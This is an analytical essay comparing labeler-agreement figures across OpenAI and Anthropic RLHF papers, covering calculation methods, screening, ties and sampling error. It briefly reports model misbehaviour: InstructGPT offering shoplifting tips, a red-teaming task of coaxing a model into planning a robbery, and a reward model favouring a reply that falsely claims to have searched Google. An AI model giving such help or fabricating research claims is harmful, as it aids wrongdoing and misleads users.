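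Some of the gain may come from labelers settling on a shared rule, even if neither had made a mistake or given in. The instructions leave open how to weigh an inaccuracy against a missing point, and two people who settle that question on one post will tend to agree on the next post that raises it. Shared rules like this are useful for writing instructions, and the researchers did use their early discussions that way.

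Two pairs of researchers could test this by discussing the same comparisons separately. If discussion mainly uncovers mistakes, both pairs should reach the same answers. If it mainly produces conformity, the members of each pair will agree with each other, but the two pairs will differ about as often as before. The 2020 paper has no such test. Some of the 95 percent agreement probably comes from corrected mistakes, since many summaries contain errors that a colleague can point to. But that figure measures agreement after discussion, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 73 percent between people who hadn't talked.

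### Dropping weak labelers and watching for drift

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding the labelers who agreed with researchers least didn't improve the reward model, though it should have if agreement measures quality. They also tried filtering by confidence. For each labeler, they looked for the point on the nine-point scale above which they expected the labeler's choices to match theirs 80 percent of the time. Labels below that point were less useful for training the reward model than labels above it, but removing them still made the model worse.

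Labels that match the researchers' 65 percent of the time are still right more often than not, and the reward model averages over thousands of them. Removing labels also leaves less training data. The researchers found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so dropping a quarter of the labels would lower it by about half a point unless the remaining labels were enough cleaner to make up for the loss. The worst labelers had also already left, which limits the benefit of another round of filtering.

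This test could miss a bad habit shared by most of the labelers, though, because the researchers scored a reward model by how well it predicted other choices by the same group. If a few people with low agreement didn't share the habit, removing them would have looked like an improvement, or at least harmless.

Filtering individual comparisons gives a similar result. Gooding and Mansoor took the comparisons with more than one label and built training sets of 2,000 with different levels of labeler agreement. The reward model trained on the most disputed comparisons did worst, but the one trained on a mixture did better than the one trained only on the comparisons with the most agreement.

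The researchers also worried that their labelers' standards might shift over the months, as people got used to the task and new labelers joined. To check, they included comparisons between an imitation model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labelers preferred each. A change in that rate would have suggested that the labelers' preferences were changing. The rate stayed about the same, "within noise".

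How reassuring this is depends on the noise, which the authors don't report. With 400 comparisons in a batch, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and a shift of less than 5 points between batches would be hard to see. The check would also miss any habit the labelers had from the first day, since it detects only changes. And because it used only imitation models, it couldn't pick up a change in how labelers reacted to summaries from the RLHF policies, which became a bigger part of the work as the project went on.

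## What does InstructGPT's 73 percent measure?

The 73 percent in the InstructGPT paper is the rate at which two hired labelers agreed with each other. It doesn't measure their agreement with the researchers or with the customers whose requests they were judging. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6±1.5 percent of the time, and a separate group of held-out labelers, who produced none of it, agreed 77.3±1.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compare both rates with the 73±4 percent agreement between researchers in the summarization work, but the equivalent figure from that project is the 72 percent agreement between two labelers.

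### Ranking answers for strangers

About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI did the labeling. The 2020 labelers had judged only summaries, while these judged answers to prompts, the requests that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as an advertisement or a story. Most of the rest asked for ideas, conversation, rewriting or answers to questions. Only 4 percent asked for a summary.

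For each prompt, a labeler saw four to nine answers. They graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers from best to worst.

Labelers had to guess what the customer wanted, often from very little text. Half of the prompts in the reward model's training data were no longer than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a quarter were no longer than 20. The researchers wrote some example prompts that imitate real ones. One is an unfinished sentence saying that Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day "and brings back a", so a labeler can safely assume that the user wants it finished. Another reads "start with where", which could mean many things.

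Skipping the least clear prompts probably raised the agreement rate, because two people are most likely to disagree when neither knows what the user wanted. Prompts that were only somewhat unclear stayed in the data, and labelers marked 7.9 percent of test set prompts as having unclear intent.

Two labelers who misread a prompt in the same way count as agreeing. One example prompt asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for "my career". Both labelers might favour a list about switching jobs when the user wants to enjoy the job they have. Labelers wrote about a fifth of the reward model's training prompts themselves, and the writer of a prompt knows what they meant by it. The researchers could have checked how often shared misreadings happen by comparing the writer's ranking with those of other labelers, but they report no such comparison.

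Labelers also didn't know how people would use an answer. Early in the project, the researchers asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation. A toxic sentence does harm in a customer service chat but can be useful for training a toxicity detector.

### Different priorities in training and evaluation

When labelers ranked answers for the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation instructions made an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

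The order of priorities matters in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and InstructGPT replies with a paragraph of tips. The paper attributes this to having prioritized helpfulness in the training data. If a labeler had to rank that reply against a polite refusal, the tips should probably win under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions. A careful labeler could therefore correctly give opposite answers to the same comparison at different stages of the project.

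Ouyang and colleagues did this because teaching a model to refuse raises hard design questions. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests. But their choice means that the InstructGPT paper has two standards for a correct label. The training labels could be very accurate by the standard labelers were using and less accurate by the one the researchers cared about most. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons labelers would judge differently under the two sets of instructions, or which set they were following when they agreed 72.6 percent of the time.

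### What the authors don't say about the calculation

The agreement figures take up one short paragraph, and neither the main text nor the appendices explain how the authors calculated them. The version Ouyang and colleagues published at NeurIPS repeats the figures, also without explanation. In its checklist, they state that they did not include the code and data needed to reproduce their main results, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures.

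The 73 percent is probably the share of answer pairs that two labelers put in the same order, since the authors compare it with a rate from a two-option task. Such a rate doesn't show whether labelers agree on the best answer. Suppose one labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D. A second labeler who ranks them B, A, C, D agrees on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent, but picks a different best answer. If the second ranking were A, B, D, C, the rate would still be 83 percent, but the two would agree on the best answer. If the authors did count pairs, chance agreement is 50 percent, and the chance-corrected scores are 0.45 for the training labelers and 0.55 for the held-out labelers. A ranking of nine answers contains six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, so long rankings would dominate the rate unless the authors averaged within each prompt first.

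Ties could matter more. The researchers encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied. They dropped ties when they trained the reward model, but they don't say what they did with them when measuring agreement. Suppose that each of two labelers independently ties 20 percent of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, both labelers have a preference on 64, only one does on 32, and both mark a tie on 4. If they agree on 73 percent of the 64, which is about 47 pairs, there are at least two possible results:

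- Dropping every pair with a tie gives 73 percent.
- Keeping all 100 pairs, and counting a tie against a preference as a disagreement, gives (47 + 4) / 100 = 51 percent.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent. It shares four authors with the InstructGPT paper, so I would guess that the 73 percent also excludes such comparisons.

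The authors also don't say how many prompts had two or more labelers, and so could count toward the agreement figures, or how they chose those prompts. In their discussion of limitations, they write that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, for cost reasons.

The margins give a rough idea of the sample size. According to a caption in the paper, error bars throughout are 95 percent confidence intervals. If that includes the agreement figures, a margin of ±1.5 points implies about 3,400 independent pairs. If the margin is one standard error, as in the 2020 summarization paper, it implies about 900. But pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C. At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, 3,400 pairs could come from about 90 to 570 prompts, and if the authors treated every pair as independent, the real uncertainty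 is larger than ±1.5. The summarization paper's 73±4 percent, which is cited in the same paragraph, uses one standard error, so the two margins may be of different kinds.

The 72.6 percent figure is an average over very different tasks, and the InstructGPT paper doesn't report agreement for each task. About 18 percent of the prompts asked for classification or answers to questions, where one answer is often plainly wrong. If labelers agreed 90 percent of the time on those, they agreed about 69 percent of the time on the rest.

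### The screening test

The training labelers had all passed a screening test, which had four parts:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and answers could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were sexual, violent or political. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
- **Ranking.** Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often the rankings agreed with theirs.
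- **Writing.** Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed some tact, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so they used this to build a team with wide coverage.

The researchers used "soft cutoffs" of 75 percent agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average writing grade of 6. They made the final choice subjectively.

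The paper compares labelers' rankings of answers with the researchers' own only in the ranking part of the test. It gives the cutoff but not the scores, and it doesn't report how often labelers agreed with researchers during the actual labeling. The 75 percent cutoff shouldn't be used as an estimate of that rate, because it was flexible, the test comparisons may have been easier or harder than those in the training data, and some people probably passed partly by luck, as with the 2020 entry test.

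The same cutoff may have been easy to reach on the flagging part. If one in four test items was sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have agreed with the researchers 75 percent of the time, though that candidate would probably have done badly on the writing part. The paper doesn't report the share of sensitive items.

Three of the test's four parts deal with sensitive content, but labelers marked only 6.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts as containing any. Most rankings required the labeler to judge whether a story was good or an answer was right, and only the ranking part of the test measured that.

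### Why did the unscreened labelers agree more?

The held-out labelers came from the same vendors and agreed with each other 4.7 points more often than the screened labelers did, even though they took no screening test. The difference is a little over two standard errors if the reported margins are standard errors, and more than four if they are 95 percent intervals, so it is probably not just noise from a small number of comparisons. But the paper doesn't report how many held-out labelers there were, and if there were only a few, they could have happened to think alike.

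The simplest explanation is that the two groups judged different comparisons. The held-out labelers produced no training data, so their rate must come from something else, presumably the final evaluation. If the other rate comes from the training data, the training labelers had the harder job. Most training comparisons used answers from models that had only learned to imitate labelers' own writing. The evaluation also included GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, which often didn't attempt the task at all. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85±3 percent of the time. Two people drawn from a group with that preference will agree on at least

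0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 74.5 percent

of those comparisons, and on more if the 15 percent of votes for GPT-3 are concentrated on a few prompts. The evaluation instructions also spelled out how to weigh truthfulness, harmlessness and helpfulness, which could have raised agreement further. I find this explanation the most likely, but it fails if both rates come from the evaluation, and the authors don't say whether they do.

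The screening itself might have lowered agreement. The researchers deliberately looked for people who noticed different kinds of offensive content, and someone who notices an insult that others miss will rank the answers differently. But this can't account for much of the gap. If the training labelers had agreed 77.3 percent of the time on all the prompts without sensitive content, their agreement on the other 6.9 percent would have to be

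(72.6 − 0.931 × 77.3) / 0.069 ≈ 9 percent

to bring the average down to 72.6. That is far below chance. Answers to harmless prompts can also be offensive, so the relevant share is somewhat higher than 6.9 percent, but it would have to be several times higher.

The held-out labelers may have relied on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer or tidier answer. The 2019 labelers showed that people who share a shortcut can agree very often. The paper's one relevant result is that the held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did, with both groups comparing the models against the same baseline. Any shortcut the held-out labelers used led them to the same overall verdict. But this isn't strong evidence against a shortcut, because GPT-3's answers were often so poor that almost any rule would have favoured InstructGPT. For example,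 one prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. GPT-3 gave three wrong definitions, each followed by the same request to use the word in a sentence, while InstructGPT wrote about a woman named Lori who stumbles upon a marketing job. Comparing the held-out labelers with the researchers would have been a better test.

Changes to the instructions may also have played a part. The researchers kept amending them during the project, so two training labelers who ranked the same prompt months apart may have been following different versions. The held-out labelers probably worked over a shorter period. Separating these explanations would require both groups to rank the same answers under the same instructions.

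### Predicting the choices of other labelers

A reward model could have learned the quirks of a few dozen individuals instead of preferences they shared. To check, Ouyang and colleagues divided their training labelers into five groups with about the same amount of data each. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested how often it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this with each group left out once, using three random seeds each time.

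The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6±0.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.4±0.4 percent for labelers whose data they had trained on. An appendix swaps the two figures, almost certainly by mistake, since a model should do better on people it has learned from. The authors call the left-out group "held-out" too, but its members were training labelers who had passed the screening test. The experiment included no choices by the unscreened labelers, whose agreement rate was 77.3 percent.

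The reward models beat random guessing by 22.4 points on familiar labelers and by 19.6 points, about seven eighths as much, on the left-out ones. If the models had mostly learned individual quirks, their accuracy on the left-out labelers would have been much closer to 50 percent. The preferences they learned were therefore mostly shared by the labelers.

But the small drop doesn't show that the labelers agreed with each other closely. The reward model's input doesn't identify the labeler, so the model learns a blend of everyone's preferences, and removing a fifth of the labelers doesn't change that blend much. The main sign of disagreement between individuals is that both figures are far below 100 percent.

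The left-out labelers were also very similar to the others. They had all passed the same test, which included agreeing with the researchers' rankings, and could ask questions in the same chat room. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike conclude in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI blog post that announced InstructGPT, that the models "haven't solely overfit" to the training labelers' preferences. They add that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

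This test would not detect a bias that all the labelers shared, and the InstructGPT paper contains a probable example. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is part of the reason InstructGPT hedges on simple questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there are too many unpredictable factors to say, and then listed several. The researchers think the pumpkin would probably explode. If all five groups of labelers had learned to reward this kind of caution, a reward model trained on data from four groups would have predicted the fifth group's preference for it very well.

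## What does Anthropic's 63 percent measure?

Anthropic's 63 percent measures labeler-researcher agreement. On about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers' choices matched those of Bai and colleagues about 63 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues had picked the workers mainly by how well they wrote and checked agreement only afterwards, whereas OpenAI used agreement to choose its labelers. The paper gives no agreement rate between two workers or between two researchers, so it is hard to tell how much agreement the task allowed.

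### Workers who asked their own questions

The workers both wrote the requests and judged the replies. In the helpfulness task, a worker asked for help with anything that fits in a text conversation, picked the more helpful and honest of the model's two replies at each turn, and then continued the conversation. In the red-teaming task, the worker tried to make the model misbehave, for example by getting it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. A conversation usually contained about four comparisons.

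Anthropic's workers knew what they were asking for, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a customer meant. The Anthropic researcher who read the conversation later also had to guess. If a worker describes a painful family situation and wants sympathy, but the researcher prefers the reply with practical advice, the worker is probably right about the user's intent, yet the pair still counts as a disagreement. The workers' advantage is limited, because they were paid to come up with conversations and presumably invented many of their needs.

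The sample came from a dataset of 140,000 comparisons, about 44,000 of them from red-teaming, so a random draw of 320 would include about 100 red-teaming comparisons. The paper doesn't give separate agreement rates for the two tasks. In an early version of the red-teaming task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the less harmful reply, and the researchers found that this confusing setup often led to errors in the data.

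Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, and were instructed to choose a button near the middle if both were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference. As in the 2020 summarization work, this should have raised the agreement rate, but it did not remove comparisons that only the researcher found close.

The paper says that workers could largely decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The instructions on honesty were quite specific, though. In one example, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 for a flight on October 8th is "a terrible response", because the model can't know that. A better reply would state that the model has no current prices and estimate a few hundred dollars. Workers had more freedom to weigh a thorough reply against a short one, or a friendly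 reply against a direct one.

### Selecting for good writing

Bai and colleagues started with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of them produced some 80 percent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, and kept the best writers. They vetted people from Upwork in a similar way and ended up with around 30 regular workers. They also banned a few who produced very poor data.

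They did this because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also have better judgment about replies. Writing was easier to check than judgment, and they hoped a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter quality control. The paper doesn't compare the agreement rates of better and worse writers to test the conjecture.

An appendix explains why the researchers did not rely on agreement. They had workers review each other's conversations and rate each choice. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two replies on these topics. The researchers then tried scoring workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but these scores didn't match the researchers' spot-checks of conversations the same workers had written.

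The researchers treated this as a problem with the scores. It could also mean that writing an interesting conversation and judging replies are different skills, and that Anthropic selected for the wrong one. Both explanations fit what the appendix reports.

The reviewing experiment must have produced data on agreement between workers, but the paper doesn't report a rate. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a later project that also used crowdworkers, found that they agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons. When workers gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 61.7 percent of the time. Anthropic also collected the two kinds of judgment separately, so a rate in the high 60s is a reasonable guess for its workers, though the two projects had different workers, models and instructions.

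### How precise is the 63 percent?

If the 320 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 320) ≈ 2.7 points

The 95 percent interval for the 63 percent figure runs from about 58 to 68 percent. Corrected for chance, 63 percent is a score of 0.26, with an interval from about 0.15 to 0.37. The real uncertainty is larger if some comparisons came from the same conversation, or if only one or two researchers labeled the data. The paper doesn't report how many researchers did the labeling.

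The sample is too small for the researchers to have used it to tell good workers from bad ones and decide whom to keep. If about 20 people labeled 80 percent of it, each labeled about 13 comparisons, and the standard error of one person's agreement rate is about 13 points.

The sample also covers only the first two of three batches. The third came from models that the team retrained with RLHF about once a week, and the team expects that the quality of its workers improved over the project. But the comparisons got harder. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74 percent of the time on the first batch, 70 percent on the second and 67 percent on the third.

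The researchers suspect that the 320 comparisons are "a poor subsample of the data", because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. A formula they fitted to the helpfulness data puts the accuracy of their largest model at about 72 percent. With 320 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a drop of 4 points could be bad luck. Whatever the cause, it might have lowered the researchers' agreement with the workers too. Suppose that the reward model got 68 percent on the sample instead of 72, and that agreement between researchers and workers fell in the same proportion, measured from the 50 percent expected by chance. The rate on typical comparisons would then be

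50 + 13 × (22 / 18) ≈ 66 percent

This correction is smaller than the sampling error, and it works only if the sample was unusually hard for everyone. It would still describe the full data if the sample happened to contain comparisons on which the workers were careless. If the reward model just did worse on the sample by chance, no correction is needed.

### How the model could agree with researchers more than the workers did

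Bai and colleagues measured how often they, the workers and the reward model agreed with one another on the same 320 comparisons. They chart the results but give a number in the text for only one of the three pairs.

| Pair | What the text reports |
|---|---|
| Reward model and workers | highest agreement |
| Largest reward model and researchers | slightly higher than the pair below |
| Workers and researchers | about 63% |

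The top result is expected, since the model learned to predict the workers' choices. The second is more surprising, because the model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, despite never having seen those choices on these comparisons.

This can happen because a single label reflects both what workers tend to prefer and one person's slips on one occasion. The model learns from many labels, so the slips partly cancel out. For example, suppose that on every comparison there is one reply that most workers would pick. A given worker picks it 78 percent of the time, a researcher picks it 73 percent of the time, and the model picks it 80 percent of the time, all independently. Two parties agree when both pick it or both miss it:

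- **Model and worker:** 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.22 ≈ 67 percent
- **Model and researcher:** 0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.27 ≈ 64 percent
- **Worker and researcher:** 0.78 × 0.73 + 0.22 × 0.27 ≈ 63 percent

These made-up numbers reproduce the order in the paper. The model can produce this order without any information about the researchers, as long as it picks the workers' usual choice slightly more often than a single worker does.

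The difference in the paper could also be noise. If the model and the workers disagreed on a third of the sample, or about 107 comparisons, the researchers agreed with exactly one of the two on each. A gap of 2 points would mean the researchers agreed with the model about 57 times and with the workers about 50. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. A safer conclusion is that the model matched the researchers about as often as the workers did.

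Later studies have found much larger gaps of this kind. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 had an agreement score of 0.58 with the workers' average rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. In the disagreements they examined between o3 and the workers, the researchers tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

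*AlphaDiana* (2026), which tests AI agents on reasoning tasks, had three people sort steps of the agents' work into six categories. Pairs of them agreed on 63 percent of the steps on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with a single person on 76 percent and with the majority on 91 percent. On a separate set where people could see the model's labels, the gap disappeared. The models had not learned from these labelers, so the results are not direct evidence about Anthropic's, but they show that people's individual labels can be noisy enough for a model to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

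Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, though, and the model may follow one more consistently than any single worker does.

### Testing the model on Anthropic's own examples

Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether the reward model had learned to prefer good behaviour "according to some independent standard", so they tested it on the HHH evaluation, a set of paired replies that Anthropic had put together earlier. The evaluation covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three qualities of the assistant described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). One reply in each pair counts as the better one, and the reward model chose it 86 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75 percent on the same test, reported by the team behind Google's PaLM language model.

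This test is better evidence about the labels than the 63 percent in one respect, because its answers did not come from the workers. They came from Anthropic, though, and all 22 people who wrote the 2021 paper also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the test is not independent of the researchers. It measures how well the model learned what Anthropic considers good behaviour.

The 86 percent is also much higher than the model's agreement with the researchers on the 320 comparisons, which was only slightly above 63 percent, most likely because the pairs behind the 86 percent are easier. A test writer looks for examples in which one reply is clearly better, while the 320 comparisons contain whatever two replies the model produced. A model can do well on clear cases and still be close to guessing on many of the less clear ones.

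The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because 75 percent is an average over individuals. A model that combines many people's judgments can beat that average without being better than a group of them voting.

Bai and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the workers' data taught the reward model "the desired lessons". But the model may have learned some of those lessons earlier, because the team first trained it on comparisons made from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Wikipedia. Testing the model after that first stage would show how much the workers' labels added.

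The reward model was confidently wrong on three of the pairs, all of them failures of honesty. In each, it preferred a reply that sounds thorough and sophisticated but contains misleading information over one that admits it doesn't know the answer. The worst case is a question about how US presidential elections work. The better reply says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The worse one says it ran a Google search, cites a government website, and explains that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

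The paper points out that Anthropic researchers wrote the bad reply, while the reward model was trained on replies written by models, so the reply may have been unfamiliar to it. That is plausible, but the workers could also have taught the reward model to make this mistake. Their expanded instructions warned them never to reward the language model for claiming to have looked something up, because it had no internet access. The instructions also asked them to check facts and to treat any web link "with great suspicion", since the model often invented websites. But workers still often preferred replies with dead links.

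The paper doesn't count these cases, so it is unclear how much of the data they affect. Some workers may never have opened the expanded instructions, which were on a separate page. A reply with a dead link can also be the better of the two if the other is useless. But a worker can check a link in a few seconds, and the authors call dead links "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk". If workers often failed to catch them, they probably also missed many false claims that take longer to check.

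The labels carried some information about honesty. Large models trained on them did better on TruthfulQA, and the authors think the instructions on honesty are probably the reason. They still don't expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest. In one of their examples, the trained model gets some details wrong when explaining the origin of the word "gaol", and most readers would need a reference book to notice. A worker comparing that reply with a correct one would have little reason to mark it down.

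## Was Anthropic's agreement really lower than OpenAI's?

Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers less often than OpenAI's labelers agreed with theirs in the 2020 summarization project, and the gap is probably too big to be sampling noise. After correcting for chance, Anthropic's workers did about as well as OpenAI's 2019 labelers. Bai and colleagues call their 63 percent agreement poor compared with both the summarization paper and InstructGPT, but the InstructGPT figures measure agreement between two labelers, not between a labeler and a researcher. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether Anthropic's workers or InstructGPT's labelers agreed more.

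### The figures in one table

The rows are grouped by who agreed with whom, since only rates of the same kind are comparable.

| Paper | Who agreed | Options | Raw rate | Chance-corrected | Ties | Outputs compared | Labeler selection | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | 2 | 63% | 0.26 | Workers' weakest preferences dropped | About 320 pairs of chat replies | Writing quality | None given (one standard error is about 2.7) |
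| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | 2 | 77±2% | 0.54 | Dropped if either person was indifferent | Pairs from the small imitation model | Agreement with researchers | One standard error |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | 2 | 73±3% | 0.46 | As above | All training data | As above | One standard error |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Labeler and researcher | 4 | 44±5% (sentiment), 38±5% (TL;DR) | 0.25, 0.17 | No tie option | Starting model's outputs | Agreement with trusted labelers | Undefined, probably one standard error |
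| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labelers | 4 to 9, ranked | 72.6±1.5% | 0.45 | Not stated | Not stated, probably training data | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | 95% interval, if the paper's general note applies |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two held-out labelers | 4 to 9, ranked | 77.3±1.3% | 0.55 | Not stated | Not stated, probably the final evaluation | No screening | As above |
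| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 | Probably as above | All training data | Agreement with researchers | None given |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers | 4 | 38±2% (sentiment), 46±2% (TL;DR) | 0.17, 0.28 | No tie option | Starting model's outputs | Agreement with trusted labelers | Undefined, probably one standard error |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73±4% | 0.46 | Dropped if either person was indifferent | Pairs from the small imitation model | – | One standard error |
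| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | 4 | 62±5% (sentiment), 61±5% (TL;DR) | 0.49, 0.48 | No tie option | Starting model's outputs | – | Undefined, probably one standard error |

The corrected scores for InstructGPT assume that agreement was measured on pairs of answers. If it was instead measured by how often two labelers chose the same best answer out of four to nine, chance agreement would be 11 to 25 percent and the training labelers' corrected score would be between 0.63 and 0.69. That seems unlikely, because in the 2019 paper the researchers' own corrected scores for agreement with each other on a best-of-four task were only 0.49 and 0.48.

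Most of the gap between Anthropic's 63 percent agreement and the 2019 labelers' 44 and 38 percent comes from the number of options labelers had. After correcting for chance agreement, the scores are 0.26 for Anthropic and 0.25 and 0.17 for the 2019 tasks. Each 2019 score has a standard error of about 0.07, so even the lower one is only about one standard error below Anthropic's.

The correction accounts for chance matches, but choosing among four outputs is still harder than choosing between two. Suppose that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, and that two labelers always reject the bad ones but choose at random between summaries of equal quality. They pick the same best summary half the time, for a corrected score of 0.33. If they judge all six pairs instead, they agree on the four that match a good summary with a bad one and, on average, on half of the other two, which is 83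 percent agreement and a corrected score of 0.67. The 2019 labelers would therefore probably have scored higher on pairs, and Anthropic's workers may have agreed with their researchers less than the 2019 labelers agreed with theirs.

### Comparing the 63 percent with the summarization labelers

Stiennon and colleagues report two main rates of the same kind as Anthropic's, 73 percent for the whole training set and 77 percent for the pairs from the small imitation model. Treating Anthropic's 320 comparisons as independent, the standard errors of the two gaps are

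√(2.7² + 3²) ≈ 4.0 points, and √(2.7² + 2²) ≈ 3.4 points.

The gaps are 10 and 14 points, or about 2.5 and 4 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap of at least 10 points about one time in 75, and a gap of at least 14 points less than one time in 10,000. The 95 percent interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

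The comparisons aren't fully independent, since an Anthropic conversation typically contains about four of them, but this probably matters little. The standard test set holds 5 percent of the data, or about 7,000 comparisons. If the researchers drew 320 of them at random, only about one in eight would share a conversation with another one in the sample. The number of researchers matters more. If only one or two people did the labeling and their habits made the sample equivalent to 160 independent comparisons, the smaller gap would shrink to about 2 standard errors.

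The 73 percent is the better figure to compare with Anthropic's, because the 77 percent probably comes from unusually easy pairs. On the pairs from the small imitation model, the larger reward model matched the researchers' choices 78.0±3.9 percent of the time and the labelers' choices 70.8±1.8 percent of the time. For the smaller reward model, the figures were 72.2 and 65.8 percent. If the researchers happened to label easier pairs, both people and models would match them more often. The reward models would also match researchers more often if researchers made fewer mistakes than labelers, but as the section on that paper showed, this can't explain why labelers matched researchers more often than researchers matched each other.

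Even the 73 percent includes many pairs that were easier than Anthropic's. About a third of the summarization comparisons set an imitation model's summary against the poster's own, while Anthropic's workers compared two replies that models had written. If labelers matched researchers 80 percent of the time on those easy pairs, they must have matched them on about

(73 − 0.33 × 80) / 0.67 ≈ 69.5 percent

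of the rest. The gap to Anthropic would then be 6 or 7 points, and sampling noise could plausibly produce that. The 80 percent is a guess, since Stiennon and colleagues report only that their best labelers reached about 85 percent on such pairs.

The tie rules also favour OpenAI, but not by much. Anthropic's rule covers only the workers' indifference, not the researchers'. If the Anthropic researchers had no real preference on one comparison in ten and picked at random, dropping those comparisons would raise the rate from 63 to about 64.5 percent. For the rate to reach 73 percent this way, the researchers would have had to guess on 43 percent of the comparisons.

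If the 320 comparisons were also unusually hard, as Bai and colleagues suspect, the typical rate might have been nearer 66 percent. Together, the easier pairs, the tie rule and the unrepresentative sample could account for most of the 10-point gap, but each of these adjustments rests on an assumption that favours Anthropic.

### Causes that the papers cannot separate

The two projects also differed in their tasks, how they trained labelers, and whether they selected labelers for agreement. Each of these differences could have lowered Anthropic's agreement rate, and neither paper varied one while holding the others fixed.

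Bai and colleagues chose conversation because they wanted the most intuitive and familiar task possible. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. But two people can have strong intuitions about the same reply and still disagree. OpenAI's labelers could check a summary against its source text and had written criteria for what a good one contains, while a chat reply often comes with neither. About 30 percent of Anthropic's comparisons also came from red-teaming, where there may be little difference between two replies if neither is harmful.

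Training probably mattered too. OpenAI's summarization labelers got feedback on their choices and discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room. Anthropic's workers also had a chat room, but Bai and colleagues describe it as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. Anthropic deliberately left most judgments to the workers, so lower agreement with researchers is unsurprising.

The reward model results give some support to the view that Anthropic's workers and researchers had different standards. Anthropic's model agreed with the workers more than with the researchers, while OpenAI's larger model agreed with the researchers more than with the labelers. If Anthropic's researchers had wanted the same things as the workers and judged more carefully, its model should have agreed with the researchers more than with the workers. However, the easier pairs may explain OpenAI's result,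 and Anthropic's researchers may have been careless or rushed.

Selecting labelers for agreement raises the average, but raising it by 10 points would take strict selection. Suppose that candidates' long-run rates of agreement with the researchers have a standard deviation of 5 points. Keeping the better half would raise the average by about 4 points, and less in practice, because a short test misjudges some people. To gain 10 points, a company would have to keep only about the best 1 in 20. Selection could raise the average more if candidates vary more than this, but the papers don't report how much they varied.

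Pay could also have contributed to the difference. Workers on Mechanical Turk produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task. OpenAI paid its summarization labelers by the hour, so they had less reason to rush.

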